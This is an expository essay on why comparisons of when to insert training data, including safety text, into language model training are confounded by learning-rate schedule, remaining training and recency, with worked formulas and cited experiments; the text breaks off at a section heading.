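# Why stage-order comparisons in language model training are hard to match: learning rate, token budget and recency

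## What a stage-order comparison is, and what else moves when the data moves

A stage-order comparison tests how the timing of training data affects a language model. Researchers train several models on the same target data, such as text about how an AI system ought to behave, but place it at different points in training and then compare the finished models. A difference between the models usually isn't enough to show that early exposure works better than late exposure, or the reverse, because moving the data also changes how large an update each document causes, how much other training follows, and often how much of the text the model trains on. Each of these can change a model by itself.

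### Tokens, steps and the learning rate

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. At each training step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss (a number for how badly the model predicted that text) and the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and shifts the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Developers usually give the length of a run in tokens because the number of steps depends on the batch size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, gives 3,547 steps for the first 178.53 billion tokens. That is about 50 million tokens a step, and at that rate the full 23.8 trillion tokens would take some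 470,000 steps.

The learning rate sets how far each step goes. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, with $\theta$ the parameters, $g$ the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. Most language model developers use AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for every parameter, but $\eta$ still multiplies the result. Developers vary $\eta$ over the run according to a schedule. Nearly all schedules open with a warm-up, a short stretch in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak. After that, with $t$ the position in a run of length $T$, three shapes are common:

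- Linear decay: $\eta(t) = \eta_{\max}(1 - t/T)$.
- Cosine decay: $\eta(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\eta_{\max}(1 + \cos(\pi t/T))$, which falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end.
- Warmup-stable-decay: the rate stays at $\eta_{\max}$ for most of the run and drops only in a final stretch.

These formulas end at zero, but many runs stop a little above it. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual end point at 0 to 10% of the peak. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a cosine from $1.5\times10^{-4}$ to $1.5\times10^{-5}$ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and one from $8\times10^{-5}$ to $8\times10^{-7}$ for the largest Llama 3. Beam's cosine ends at a thousandth of its peak. So the same document can cause an update ten, a hundred or a thousand times smaller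 because it comes late in training.

A small project, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), shows how this can obscure a result. The developers trained a Tamil-first model on 43.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 6.5 billion as the rate decayed. When the decay began, they also changed the data mix and doubled the context length. The training loss dropped at that point, and they state that the curve does not show how much the rate, the data and the longer context each contributed.

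### The stages of a training run

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a broad corpus, mostly web pages. Many developers now follow it with midtraining, a shorter stage on more specialized data. Post-training comes last and turns the model into an assistant. It typically consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, then preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and often reinforcement learning.

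Researchers use these labels inconsistently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) uses "midtraining" for a stage that keeps some general text in the mix, and treats continued pretraining as the limiting case with no general text. Other researchers use "continued pretraining" for any extra training on plain text after the main pretraining run. The broader sense fits the safety experiments better, since several of them mix general text back in.

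Midtraining does not imply a particular learning rate schedule either. According to Yano and colleagues, the common practice, as in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, is to let the rate decay further from the low value at which pretraining ended. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different schedule for two models from a Japanese project. The rate rises again over a 2,000-step warm-up, stays constant for most of the 1.26 trillion midtraining tokens, and falls to zero only over the last 0.21 trillion. Safety text added during midtraining could therefore produce very different weight updates in two teams' models.

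Training on new data usually makes a model lose some of its earlier abilities. Liu and colleagues measure this forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text during fine-tuning. A model can also forget an experiment's target data if enough other training comes after it.

The ranking of learning rate schedules can also depend on the stage at which the models are tested. Yano and colleagues trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with several schedules, one of which kept the learning rate constant. Right after pretraining, the constant-rate models had a held-out loss 0.071 and 0.127 higher than that of the best decayed model. After SFT they were ahead on an average of three benchmarks, by 0.3 points for the small model and 1.1 for the large one. The 0.3-point lead is small, but the order reversed at both sizes, so testing only after pretraining would have favored the decayed schedule.

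### What hangs on timing for safety data

Each training run in a stage-order comparison is an arm. The window is the stretch of training during which the target data appears. The dose is the number of target-data tokens in it, repeats included, and the concentration is their share of all the tokens in the window. The gap is the number of training tokens between the end of the window and the test.

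For safety data, the choice of stage matters in practice because inserting text early takes more compute, since every variant needs a new pretraining run. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report using about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors for each 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on 550B tokens, and models of that size are well behind the frontier. Late insertion can start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters from some point in training, and the same checkpoint can be reused for many variants. The experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) start from three existing base models (two sizes of Gemma 3, and GLM-4.5-Air) and add between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of midtraining. Half of those tokens are synthetic documents about a fact, rule or motivation, and half are ordinary pretraining text. Every version then goes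 through the same later stages.

If inserting documents late in training works as well as inserting them early, a safety team can revise its documents many times on an existing model. But if early exposure has an effect that late exposure can't produce, the team must have its documents ready before the main run begins, and it gets roughly one attempt. Researchers have therefore begun to vary the timing deliberately. Tice and colleagues inserted documents either throughout training or only near its end. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, started the interventions after 0, 20 or 60% of the run.

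### Two questions that sound alike

A developer with a set schedule, total length and post-training recipe wants to know where in the pipeline the safety text works best. A plain comparison of two finished models answers this for that pipeline, up to the noise between runs. If late text works better because it is fresh when the model is tested, or early text works better because the learning rate was high, that effect is part of the answer and needs no correction. The answer may not carry over to a pipeline with a different schedule.

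Whether the model's state at the time of exposure matters in itself is a question about path dependence, a lasting difference between finished models that comes from the order of their training and not from its total content. Someone who suspects that a young network absorbs values more deeply than a mature one is asking this question. Here the learning rate, the dose and the gap are confounds, because each could produce the difference even if the network's maturity had no effect.

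Researchers can easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second. Liu and colleagues pretrained small models (70 and 160 million parameters) for 128B tokens on a cosine schedule and varied when code entered the mix, from 12B to 105B tokens. When code entered early, a mix with 80% code gave the best results on code. When it entered at 105B tokens, the 80% mix did substantially worse than a 10% mix. They conclude that specialized data has to arrive within a "plasticity window", while the network is still malleable. The result answers the first question, since it shows that adding a lot of code late works poorly on this schedule. It doesn't settle the second, because the learning rate also changes with the starting point. On a cosine schedule that decays to zero, the rate is about 98% of its peak at 12B tokens and about 8% at 105B. A later start also leaves fewer tokens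 in which code can appear before the run ends. A low rate does not obviously explain why a heavy mix would do worse than a light one, but it could explain why late code fails to catch up, and the experiment does not separate this effect from lost plasticity.

The gap causes the same trouble for work on safety. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) added compassion-themed documents to an already pretrained Llama model, and it cautions that data learned last "may be more salient in memory", which would inflate the measured effect. This is a recency effect, a stronger influence of data that came shortly before the test. The paper also says that mixing the documents in from the start might have worked even better.

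### Why the factors move together

The entanglement is a matter of arithmetic. Call the number of tokens before the window the start, $s$. Let $w$ be the length of the window, $g$ the gap, and $N$ the total number of training tokens up to the test. These stretches follow one another without overlap and fill the whole run, so

$$s + w + g = N.$$

If an experimenter fixes the total training length $N$ and the length $w$ of the window in which the data appears, the gap between the end of the window and the end of training is $g = N - w - s$, where $s$ is the window's start. Starting the window later therefore shortens the gap by the same number of tokens. It also changes the learning rate, because the schedule assigns a rate to each position. The experimenter varies only the timing, but a difference in results could come from the start position, the gap or the learning rate.

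Suppose two 100B-token training runs use the same learning rate schedule, which decays linearly to zero (ignoring warm-up), and both models are tested at the end. Each run includes a continuous block of 1B tokens of safety text, which starts at 10B tokens in one run and at 90B in the other.

| | Early arm | Late arm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10B | 90B |
| Window | 1B | 1B |
| Gap | 89B | 9B |
| Learning rate as the window opens | 90% of peak | 10% of peak |
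| Learning rate summed over the gap, in peak-rate tokens | 39.6B | 0.4B |

The early text produces updates about nine times as large as the late text does, but about ten times as many tokens come after it and can overwrite its effect. These differences have opposite effects on the final score. If the arms score the same, timing may not matter, or a strong early effect may have faded to the size of a weak late one. If they score differently, the gap is the net of these two effects, plus any effect of how much training the network had already had when it saw the text.

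The last row of the table shows that the gap in tokens doesn't fully measure how much later training disturbs the parameters, because tokens at a high learning rate disturb them more than tokens at a low one. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a report on a model that learns to answer search queries with web addresses, therefore measures the training after an exposure at step $t$ by its cumulative learning rate, $\Lambda = \sum_{s>t} \eta_s$, the sum of the rates at all later steps $s$. It finds that this quantity governs forgetting in that model. In the example, the early arm's rate falls from 89% of the peak to zero over 89B tokens, which is equivalent to 39.6B tokens at the peak rate. The late arm's rate falls from 9% to zero over 9B tokens, equivalent to about 0.4B. The gaps therefore differ about tenfold in tokens but nearly a hundredfold in cumulative learning rate.

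Matching the two arms on one variable leaves them different on another. If the experimenter trains the late arm for 80B more tokens to give it the same 89B gap, its run becomes 180B tokens long. If the linear decay is stretched to match, the learning rate in the late arm's window is 50% of its peak, compared with 90% in the early arm's. The late model has also had 80B more tokens of general training. A constant learning rate would remove the difference in rate but, without the extra training, would leave gaps of 89B and 9B.

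Demographers have long struggled with an identity of the same form. A person's birth year plus age equals the calendar year. A survey from a single year may find that 70-year-olds vote differently from 30-year-olds, but it cannot show whether ageing or generation is responsible, because everyone aged 70 that year belongs to the same birth cohort. Surveys from many years help only partly, because the calendar year then becomes a third possible cause.

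In training, suppose the outcome depends linearly on the start, the gap and the total length, $y = as + cg + dN$, with the window fixed. If we add any number $k$ to both $a$ and $c$ and subtract it from $d$, every prediction shifts by $k(s+g) - kN = -kw$. This shift is the same for every arm, so no amount of data can distinguish the old coefficients from the new ones. With $N$ fixed, we can estimate only the difference $a - c$. The two arms of the example differ by $80(a-c)$, with tokens in billions, so any values of $a$ and $c$ with the right difference fit.

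An experimenter has two options that a demographer lacks. Runs without any target data show the effect of total length alone, which determines $d$. The experimenter can also change the learning rate while keeping the start fixed. Both options require extra runs.

### Order effects that fade and order effects that last

Some effect of order is nearly unavoidable. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, works from the smallest possible case, one SGD step on data source A and one on source B. If A comes first, the step on B starts from parameters that have already moved by $-\eta g_A$. That displacement changes B's gradient by about $-\eta H_B g_A$, where the Hessian $H_B$ describes how B's gradient varies as the parameters move, and the B step then carries an additional $+\eta^2 H_B g_A$ into the parameters. The opposite order produces $+\eta^2 H_A g_B$ instead. The two results differ by

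$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

Both models have trained on identical data, and their parameters still differ, by an amount that shrinks fourfold when the learning rate halves. (With AdamW the effect is larger, first order in $\eta$, because the optimizer's running averages advance with every step.)

Sweeney then measured how long the difference lasts. In twenty runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the models trained in each order received sixteen more updates on identical batches from a third source. In the eighteen runs that began with a difference along the predicted direction, the median share remaining was 27% after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. Sixteen updates are a tiny fraction of a pretraining run. The experiment used plain SGD and very short exposures, and it tracked parameters rather than behaviour, so it does not show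 that order effects in general fade this fast. It does show that a difference present just after the window may already be fading.

Other traces last through much of the later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, continued training one 1-billion-parameter checkpoint in six ways, each with 500 million tokens from a different source, and gave all six models the same post-training. After SFT, the models were within about one point of one another on refusal, instruction following and capability. Identical preference optimization then cut refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the model trained on web text and by 24.0 in the one trained on safety text. The trace had survived SFT without showing in any score. The safety text had this effect only when it came last, so recency could still explain the effect, since the last text also has the smallest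 gap.

Reordering the whole of pretraining seems to have little lasting effect. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 14 to 410 million parameters after 300B tokens and found that the differences between orderings were in a few grammatical skills. One ordering raised accuracy on a type of wh-question by about 9 points on average, with the largest gains in the smallest models and none in the 410-million-parameter model.

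Whether a trace fades depends on more than the number of tokens that follow. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured a related kind of memory in small image classifiers: how much the finished network still depends on the scale of its random starting parameters. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 points across starting scales, although every network had fitted its training data. Extending the training to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) left the spread essentially unchanged. With Adam, on the same data and for the same number of epochs, the spread was 4.3 points. Das and colleagues tie forgetting to the accumulated learning rate and regularization rather than the number of epochs. Starting scale is not data order, and a small image network differs greatly from a language model, but the result is a reason not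 to assume that two gaps of equal length erase equally much.

A single test cannot distinguish a fading effect from a lasting one because it measures the effect only once. Several tests at different points in the gap can, provided that every arm gets the same training between them.

### Position in the sequence and distance between tasks

"Early or late" can mean two things. In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) study continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another. They distinguish absolute order dependence, where it matters whether tasks come near the beginning or the end of the sequence, from relative order dependence, where it matters whether two tasks are adjacent or far apart.

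Their model is a linear network that learns $P$ tasks in turn, each to completion. A matrix $X$ records how similar the inputs of each pair of tasks are, with 1 on the diagonal, and $Y$ does the same for the targets. When the inputs have many more dimensions than the hidden factors that generate them, the average total error on all tasks after the last one is

$$E = \left\| Y^{1/2}\,(I + U)^{-1}\,U^{\top} \right\|_F^2,$$

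where $U$ keeps only the entries of $X$ above the diagonal, $U^{\top}$ is its mirror image below the diagonal, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. A new order changes which similarities sit above the diagonal, and so it can change the error even though the tasks are the same.

To see what kind of order matters, Li and Hiratani start with equally similar tasks, with pairwise similarity $m$, and raise the similarity between only the tasks in positions $\mu$ and $\nu$. The error changes in proportion to a coefficient with two terms. The absolute term shrinks as either position moves later in the sequence, and the relative term depends only on the distance $\nu - \mu$. With seven tasks and $m = 0.3$, their formula gives a coefficient of about $+0.57$ for the first and second tasks and about $-0.40$ for the first and last, so making the first two tasks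 more alike raises the total error, while making the first and last more alike lowers it.

For positively related tasks, the theory implies that the least typical tasks should come first and the most typical last, and that dissimilar tasks should be next to each other. Both rules held up in image classification on three standard datasets, although the first failed in simulations when the average similarity between tasks was low. It is doubtful how far the rules apply to language models, because the theory assumes each task is trained to completion, so the learning rate and the dose drop out of the formula. A 1B-token window of safety text ends long before the model has learned everything it could from it.

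The distinction between a stage's absolute position and its distance from similar stages carries over to language model training better than the rules do. Safety text placed early in pretraining is also far from the later stage most like it, the safety examples in post-training. Moving the text towards the end of pretraining changes both its position and its distance from those examples, so a two-arm experiment can't show which change caused the result. Li and Hiratani could separate the two because they had seven tasks and could choose which pair to make similar while keeping every position fixed.

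## Learning-rate phase: how strongly the model changes when the data arrives

In the example of the two 100B-token runs, the learning rate was nine times as high when the early text arrived as when the late text did. The arithmetic of the optimizer suggests that the early text still has less effect on the final model, because a high learning rate increases both the initial change from that text and how much of it the rest of the run erases.

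### The finished model as a weighted average of its updates

AdamW changes the parameters in two ways at every step. It shrinks them all slightly towards zero (weight decay), and it adds an update computed from recent gradients:

$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters after step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that step, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength, typically 0.1 for language models. In the fraction, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ removes most of the effect of the gradient's size, so the length of the step depends mainly on $\eta_t$.

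Now follow a single update. Step $i$ adds it to the parameters. Step $i+1$ multiplies all the parameters by $(1-\eta_{i+1}\lambda)$, including the part that step $i$ has just added, and every later step does the same. If we collect what is left of every update at the last step $T$, the finished parameters turn out to be a weighted average of all of them. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, derive this for a learning rate that changes over the run:

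$$\theta_T = \sum_{i=1}^{T} c_i x_i, \qquad c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

The term $x_i = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\hat m_i/(\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon)$ is the update of step $i$ without its learning rate, divided by $\lambda$. Dividing by $\lambda$ makes the weights $c_i$ sum to 1, including the weight that remains on the random starting parameters.

The factor $\eta_i\lambda$ in $c_i$ is the learning-rate phase, which sets how strongly the model changes in response to the batch at step $i$. The product is the fraction of that change that remains after all later steps. Each term is very close to 1, so the product nearly equals $e^{-\lambda\Lambda_i}$, where $\Lambda_i$ is the cumulative learning rate after step $i$, the quantity that governed forgetting in *Octen-WebGR*. With $\eta = 3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, one step removes only 0.003% of what was there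 before, but after 100,000 such steps about 5% remains. A high learning rate therefore increases the influence of the current batch and removes more of what the model learned from earlier data.

### What the schedule does to the weights

At a constant learning rate, the average reaches back about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Dividing this by the run length $T$ gives the timescale $\tau = 1/(\eta\lambda T)$, where $\eta$ is the peak learning rate. *Power Lines* (2025) shows that, for a given schedule, $\tau$ determines the shape of the average's weights over the run, regardless of the number of steps, as long as the batch is not so large that extra text in it adds little new information.

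A timescale of 0.1 is realistic for a large model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a peak learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$ and a schedule of 1.2 million steps. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the average reaches back 125,000 steps, about a tenth of the schedule.

To see the effect of the schedule, treat the run as a continuous stretch from $t=0$ to $t=1$ and ignore warm-up. With $\tau = 0.1$, the weights are

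$$c(t) = 10\,e^{-10(1-t)} \ \text{(constant rate)}, \qquad c(t) = 10(1-t)\,e^{-5(1-t)^2} \ \text{(linear decay to zero)}.$$

A weight of 1 means that the data has exactly its proportional share of the final average.

| Position in the run | Constant: rate factor × surviving share | Constant: weight | Linear decay: rate factor × surviving share | Linear decay: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 × 0.000075 | 0.0007 | 9.5 × 0.011 | 0.10 |
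| 50% | 10 × 0.0067 | 0.07 | 5 × 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 10 × 0.61 | 6.1 | 0.5 × 0.99 | 0.49 |

At a constant rate, text at 95% of the run weighs 90 times as much as text at 50%. Under linear decay, text at 50% weighs about three times as much as text at 95%. The data is the same, so the schedule alone reverses the ranking. The largest weight under linear decay falls at $1-\sqrt{\tau}$, here 68% of the run. A longer timescale $\tau$ moves it earlier (37% for $\tau = 0.4$) and a shorter one moves it later (84% for $\tau = 0.025$).

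For the two 100B-token runs, the linear-decay formula gives the early block of safety text about 0.16% of the final average and the late block about 0.91%. A proportional share would be 1%. The late text has nearly six times the weight of the early text, even though its learning rate was roughly a ninth as high.

An experimenter can compute these weights before training, but the formula takes the updates $x_i$ as given. In a real run, each update depends on the current parameters, and so on everything the model has already seen, as Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge. These weights therefore can't capture path dependence. If early safety text changed how the network learned from later text, the later updates would be different, but the formula would give the same weights. I think of them as a baseline, the timing effect to expect from the schedule if order doesn't also change how the model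 learns.

### Re-evaluating a model on its own training data

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, checked how well such an average predicts what a real model retains. They run a finished model over every batch it trained on, in the original order, and plot the loss on each as a training re-evaluation curve. All the batches come from the same mix of text, so the curve would be flat if the model retained them equally, but it has a valley, a stretch of training whose batches the finished model predicts unusually well.

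They hypothesize that scarce, valuable data helps most in the valley. To test this, they trained models with 610 million parameters on 50B tokens each, of which 5B came from a code-heavy blend. They divided the run into ten equal segments, trained ten models with the blend in a different segment each time, and repeated this under three learning-rate schedules. In two, the rate decayed linearly, either to a tenth of its peak or to zero. In the third, it stayed at the peak for the first 70% of the run and then dropped to 1% of the peak.

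Under every schedule, the model with the lowest loss on held-out code was the one that trained on code during the lowest segment of the re-evaluation curve. When the learning rate dropped abruptly, that segment came before the drop. The ordinary training loss falls quickly after the drop, so someone who watched only that curve would probably have saved the code for the end and got a worse model.

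All 30 models beat a model trained without the code blend. Only the best placement under each schedule beat spreading the code evenly over the run, so a poorly chosen window can do worse than an even spread. Bergsma and colleagues also measured the loss on general text, which rose most when the code displaced general text in the valley. Whatever data occupies the valley benefits, as one would expect if the effect comes from the optimizer rather than a special readiness for code. These results measure loss on held-out text, though, and nobody has shown that a safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests follows the same curve.

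### A correction for how far training has come

In one of these tests, choosing a segment by the weights alone would have given the wrong one. With the learning rate, weight decay and batch size of the 610-million-parameter runs, $\tau$ is about 0.1, as in the worked example. With linear decay to zero, the largest weight then falls at about 70% of the run, but the best segment was the last tenth.

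Bergsma and colleagues attribute the mismatch to drift. An update computed early is a good step from where the parameters were at the time. By the end of training the parameters have moved so far that the same step may no longer lower the loss on that batch, and could even raise it. They therefore multiply the weight by a term that grows with the training fraction $t$, the share of the run already complete. Their predicted curve, up to scale, is

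$$\hat L(t) = 1 - c(t)^{1/2}\; t^{\,m}, \qquad m \approx 1.4\,P^{0.164}\,\tau^{-0.45},$$

where $P$ is the number of training tokens per parameter. They fitted $m$ on models of 111 million parameters, and the predicted shapes still correlated at about 0.98 with the measured ones at 3.3 billion.

For the placement test, $P$ is 82 and $m$ is about 8, which moves the predicted low point from about 70% of the run to 94%, inside the segment that won. The correction also removes the middle's advantage under linear decay in the table above, because at this timescale the predicted dip is roughly a hundred times as deep at 95% as at 50%. The reversal still holds in a narrower form, since a steep enough fall in the learning rate can move the best position from the end of the run to just before the fall.

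One experiment isolates the effect of this correction. Bergsma and colleagues trained two models of 3.9 billion parameters on the same 18B tokens, with the same learning rates, weight decay and batch size, so the weights $c_i$ were identical. One model started from random parameters and the other from a checkpoint already trained on about 900B tokens. The re-evaluation curve of the model started from the checkpoint followed the weights closely. The new model's curve stayed high until near the end because it had forgotten nearly all its early batches. Two arms can therefore use the same learning rate at every step and still retain the same text very differently. This complicates stage-order comparisons, because data in an early window always reaches a model that has had less training.

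Re-evaluation curves also can't predict which of two arms with different learning rates will have the lower held-out loss, though they can rank positions within one run. Code in the last tenth of the run that decayed to a tenth of its peak gave a lower held-out loss than many placements in the decay-to-zero runs, although its re-evaluation loss was higher. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that under some schedules the model lowers its loss on training text by memorizing it, and under others by learning patterns that carry over to new text.

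### When the last place is the worst

The same paper has a test in which recency and the learning rate favor opposite arms. Bergsma and colleagues took a 3.9-billion-parameter model whose learning rate had decayed to zero over 900B tokens of pretraining. They raised the rate again and continued for another 18B tokens, with a second linear decay to zero. They inserted 1.3B tokens of a math-heavy blend into this continuation, either at the end or from step 1,980 of 3,303, which they call halfway.

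One arm saw the math data halfway through continued training, followed by about 6B tokens of ordinary text, and the other saw it at the end. Recency alone would favor the end arm, but the learning rate was about ten times as high in the halfway window, and the halfway arm had the lower loss on held-out mathematical web text at each of three peak rates (1%, 3% and 10% of the pretraining peak). The differences were tiny, as expected from data that made up 0.14% of all training steps. At the highest peak rate, even the halfway model did worse on math than the original model did before any continued training.

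Llama 3 may be a more prominent example of the same thing. Meta tested adding the training questions from two math benchmarks, GSM8k and MATH, to a final phase it calls annealing. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8k's validation questions and 6.4% on MATH's. The 405-billion-parameter model's gains were negligible, which Meta took as a sign that its largest model reasons well enough not to need such examples.

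Bergsma and colleagues have a more mundane explanation. In the recipe for the large model, the annealing phase covers the last 40 million tokens at 16 million tokens per step, so it lasts about three steps. The learning rate starts this phase at $8\times10^{-7}$, a hundredth of its peak, and falls to zero. With a weight decay of 0.1, each of the three steps has a weight of at most $8\times10^{-8}$ in the final average, about a tenth of its share under an equal split over 1.2 million steps. The model could hardly have learned the content of the questions from those steps.

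This fits the arithmetic, but Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain a model to check it. Meta also doesn't state which schedule it used for the benchmark test on the large model. It annealed over 40 million tokens in the final model's recipe, but over 40 *billion* tokens when it used the 8-billion-parameter model to judge datasets. If it tested the large model with the short phase, the result is not evidence about whether large models benefit from late math data. A longer anneal of the same model, at a higher starting rate, would distinguish the two explanations. A safety team that adds text at the very end of a run and finds no effect faces the same ambiguity.

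### Rankings that reverse in real training runs

The clearest evidence that the learning-rate schedule determines which data order works best comes from *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026). The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200B tokens of web text, then continued for another 21B tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematical text. With a 10% share, they could put all the math in the last tenth of the continuation, or start it earlier and mix it with web text. For example, a mixture that is 20% math would take up the last half of the continuation.

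When the learning rate decayed over the whole continuation, the earlier, diluted math gave the lower final loss on math. When the rate stayed constant, the undiluted block at the end gave the lowest. The researchers changed only the learning rate. The reversal held for three sizes of math budget and for a second model with a different architecture (a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its parameters for each token). Because the early math was diluted and the late math was not, neither comparison isolates timing, but a paper that had used only one of the two schedules would have reported a clear advantage for one placement.

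In all 19 sweeps over the start of the decay, math loss was lowest when the learning rate stayed at its peak until well after the math data began to arrive, then fell over the last 10 to 40% of the math window. The model gets large updates from the math data while the rate is high, and the final decay averages out some of the noise in them.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same dependence. The developers raised the share of curated data over the last 10% of training under two learning-rate schedules. With warmup-stable-decay, where the last 10% was also the decay phase, the run with more curated data had the best benchmark score of the four runs. With cosine decay, the equivalent run scored slightly below the one without extra curated data. The developers conjecture that the model needs time to adapt to the new mix and that the learning rate at the end of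 cosine decay is too low for that. They plan further experiments.

*Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) cites a study of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens, in which an ordered curriculum's advantage over random order persisted under a constant learning rate but shrank under standard decay. The paper concludes that a report of an order effect is incomplete without the learning-rate schedule, because the effect depends on it.

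Sam and colleagues used the SmolLM2 learning rate schedule for every start time in their safety experiments. The interventions continued to the end of the run once they had begun, so every arm that received them did so during the final stretch, when the learning rate was low. Arms that started earlier also received them at the learning rates used earlier in the run. The results are a fair answer to when such interventions work best on that schedule, but without a second schedule, nobody can tell how much of the ranking of start times would carry over to another one.

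### Ways to give every arm the same learning rate

The simplest option is to hold the rate constant. The target data then changes the model equally strongly in every arm, and in the weighted average the arms differ only in the surviving share, which at a constant rate depends on the gap alone. The choice of constant still matters. At the rate in the table, text at 95% of the run weighs 90 times as much as text at 50%, but at a third of that rate it weighs 4.5 times as much.

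Constant learning rates are also unusual in practice. In Yano and colleagues' comparison, constant-rate models had a clearly higher loss right after pretraining. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues found that a 610-million-parameter model whose rate decayed linearly to zero had a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter than a model whose rate stopped at a tenth of the peak had after 200. They argue that random variation between batches limits the model late in training, and that a learning rate approaching zero averages this noise out. Constant-rate comparisons therefore produce models that developers would not normally release, and a timing effect in those models may not match the effect in a model whose rate has decayed.

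A compromise is to use a warmup-stable-decay schedule and keep all the windows inside the stable phase. Every arm then trains on its target data at the same learning rate and goes through the same decay before the test. The drawback is that no window can fall in the decay, where many developers put their specialized data.

#### Renewing the rate for each window

The experimenter can also give each window its own short schedule. One arm starts from an early checkpoint and another from a late one, and both go through the same warm-up, peak and decay while training on the target data. This would be a good test of the plasticity window that Liu and colleagues propose. If code introduced late still lagged behind despite the high learning rate, a low rate could not explain the gap.

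However, the change in rate differs between the two arms. Suppose the window's peak is half the pretraining peak. In the linear-decay example, the rate falls from 90% to 50% for the early checkpoint and jumps from 10% to 50% for the late one. Such a jump can damage the model, as it did to the 3.9-billion-parameter model at its highest renewed rate.

The optimizer state is another difference. AdamW's running averages $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ cover about the last 10 and 20 steps at the settings Bergsma and colleagues used for that model, and $\hat v$ can cover a thousand steps at other common settings. Discarding the averages at the checkpoint bases the first updates on a few batches, while keeping them means the arms start with different averages. Bergsma and colleagues found that large changes to the two settings hardly altered the shape of the re-evaluation curve, even when they switched off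 the averaging of gradients. That suggests the optimizer state matters little over a long window. They didn't reset the averages partway through a run, so a window of a few hundred steps could be more sensitive.

Gradients also get noisier as training goes on. AdamW divides each step by the size of recent gradients, including their noise, so a late step is about as long as an early one at the same learning rate. But less of the late step probably points in a useful direction.

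The learning-rate schedule used in pretraining can also affect how a checkpoint responds to later training. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters and then fine-tuned them on new data such as code and math problems. For the same amount learned, models pretrained with warmup-stable-decay forgot less of their pretraining than models pretrained with cosine decay, even where the warmup-stable-decay models had slightly worse pretraining loss. They attribute the difference to sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. A long decay tends to increase sharpness.

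So a late checkpoint from a cosine run is probably easier to disturb than an early one, and in a stage-order comparison that would look like an effect of the model's age. Reassuringly, Bergsma and colleagues found that two runs with very different early schedules had nearly the same re-evaluation curve over the last 20% of training, where their schedules coincided. But they measured how models retain their usual text, while Watts and colleagues measured how models respond to something new.

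#### Matching the summed learning rate

A third approach keeps the schedule and lengthens the window where the rate is low until the learning rates summed over each window are equal. On a decaying schedule this quickly becomes impossible. In the two 100B-token runs, the early window of 1B tokens equals about 0.9B tokens at the peak rate. All the training from 90B tokens to the end equals only 0.5B, so a late arm starting there would fall short even if every remaining token were safety text. To match the early arm, it would have to start at about 86.6B and train only on safety text to the end, which is more than thirteen times the early arm's dose. Shrinking the early window to match the late one instead cuts the early dose to about 0.1B tokens.

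Equal sums don't guarantee equal learning either. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which very small models (6 million parameters) learned English and then Spanish. The researchers trained at several learning rates and stopped every model at the same Spanish loss. The models that learned Spanish at a low rate forgot less English but needed more steps. The same amount of learning can therefore cause different amounts of forgetting, depending on whether it happens in a few large steps or many small ones.

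One could instead match the weights $c_i$, so that the target data has the same share of the final average in every arm. In the example, the early arm would then need nearly six times the dose. This would also adjust for later overwriting, which is part of the recency effect, so it only makes sense if one wants to remove the overwriting too. The correction for drift would remain.

#### Sweeping the rate in every arm

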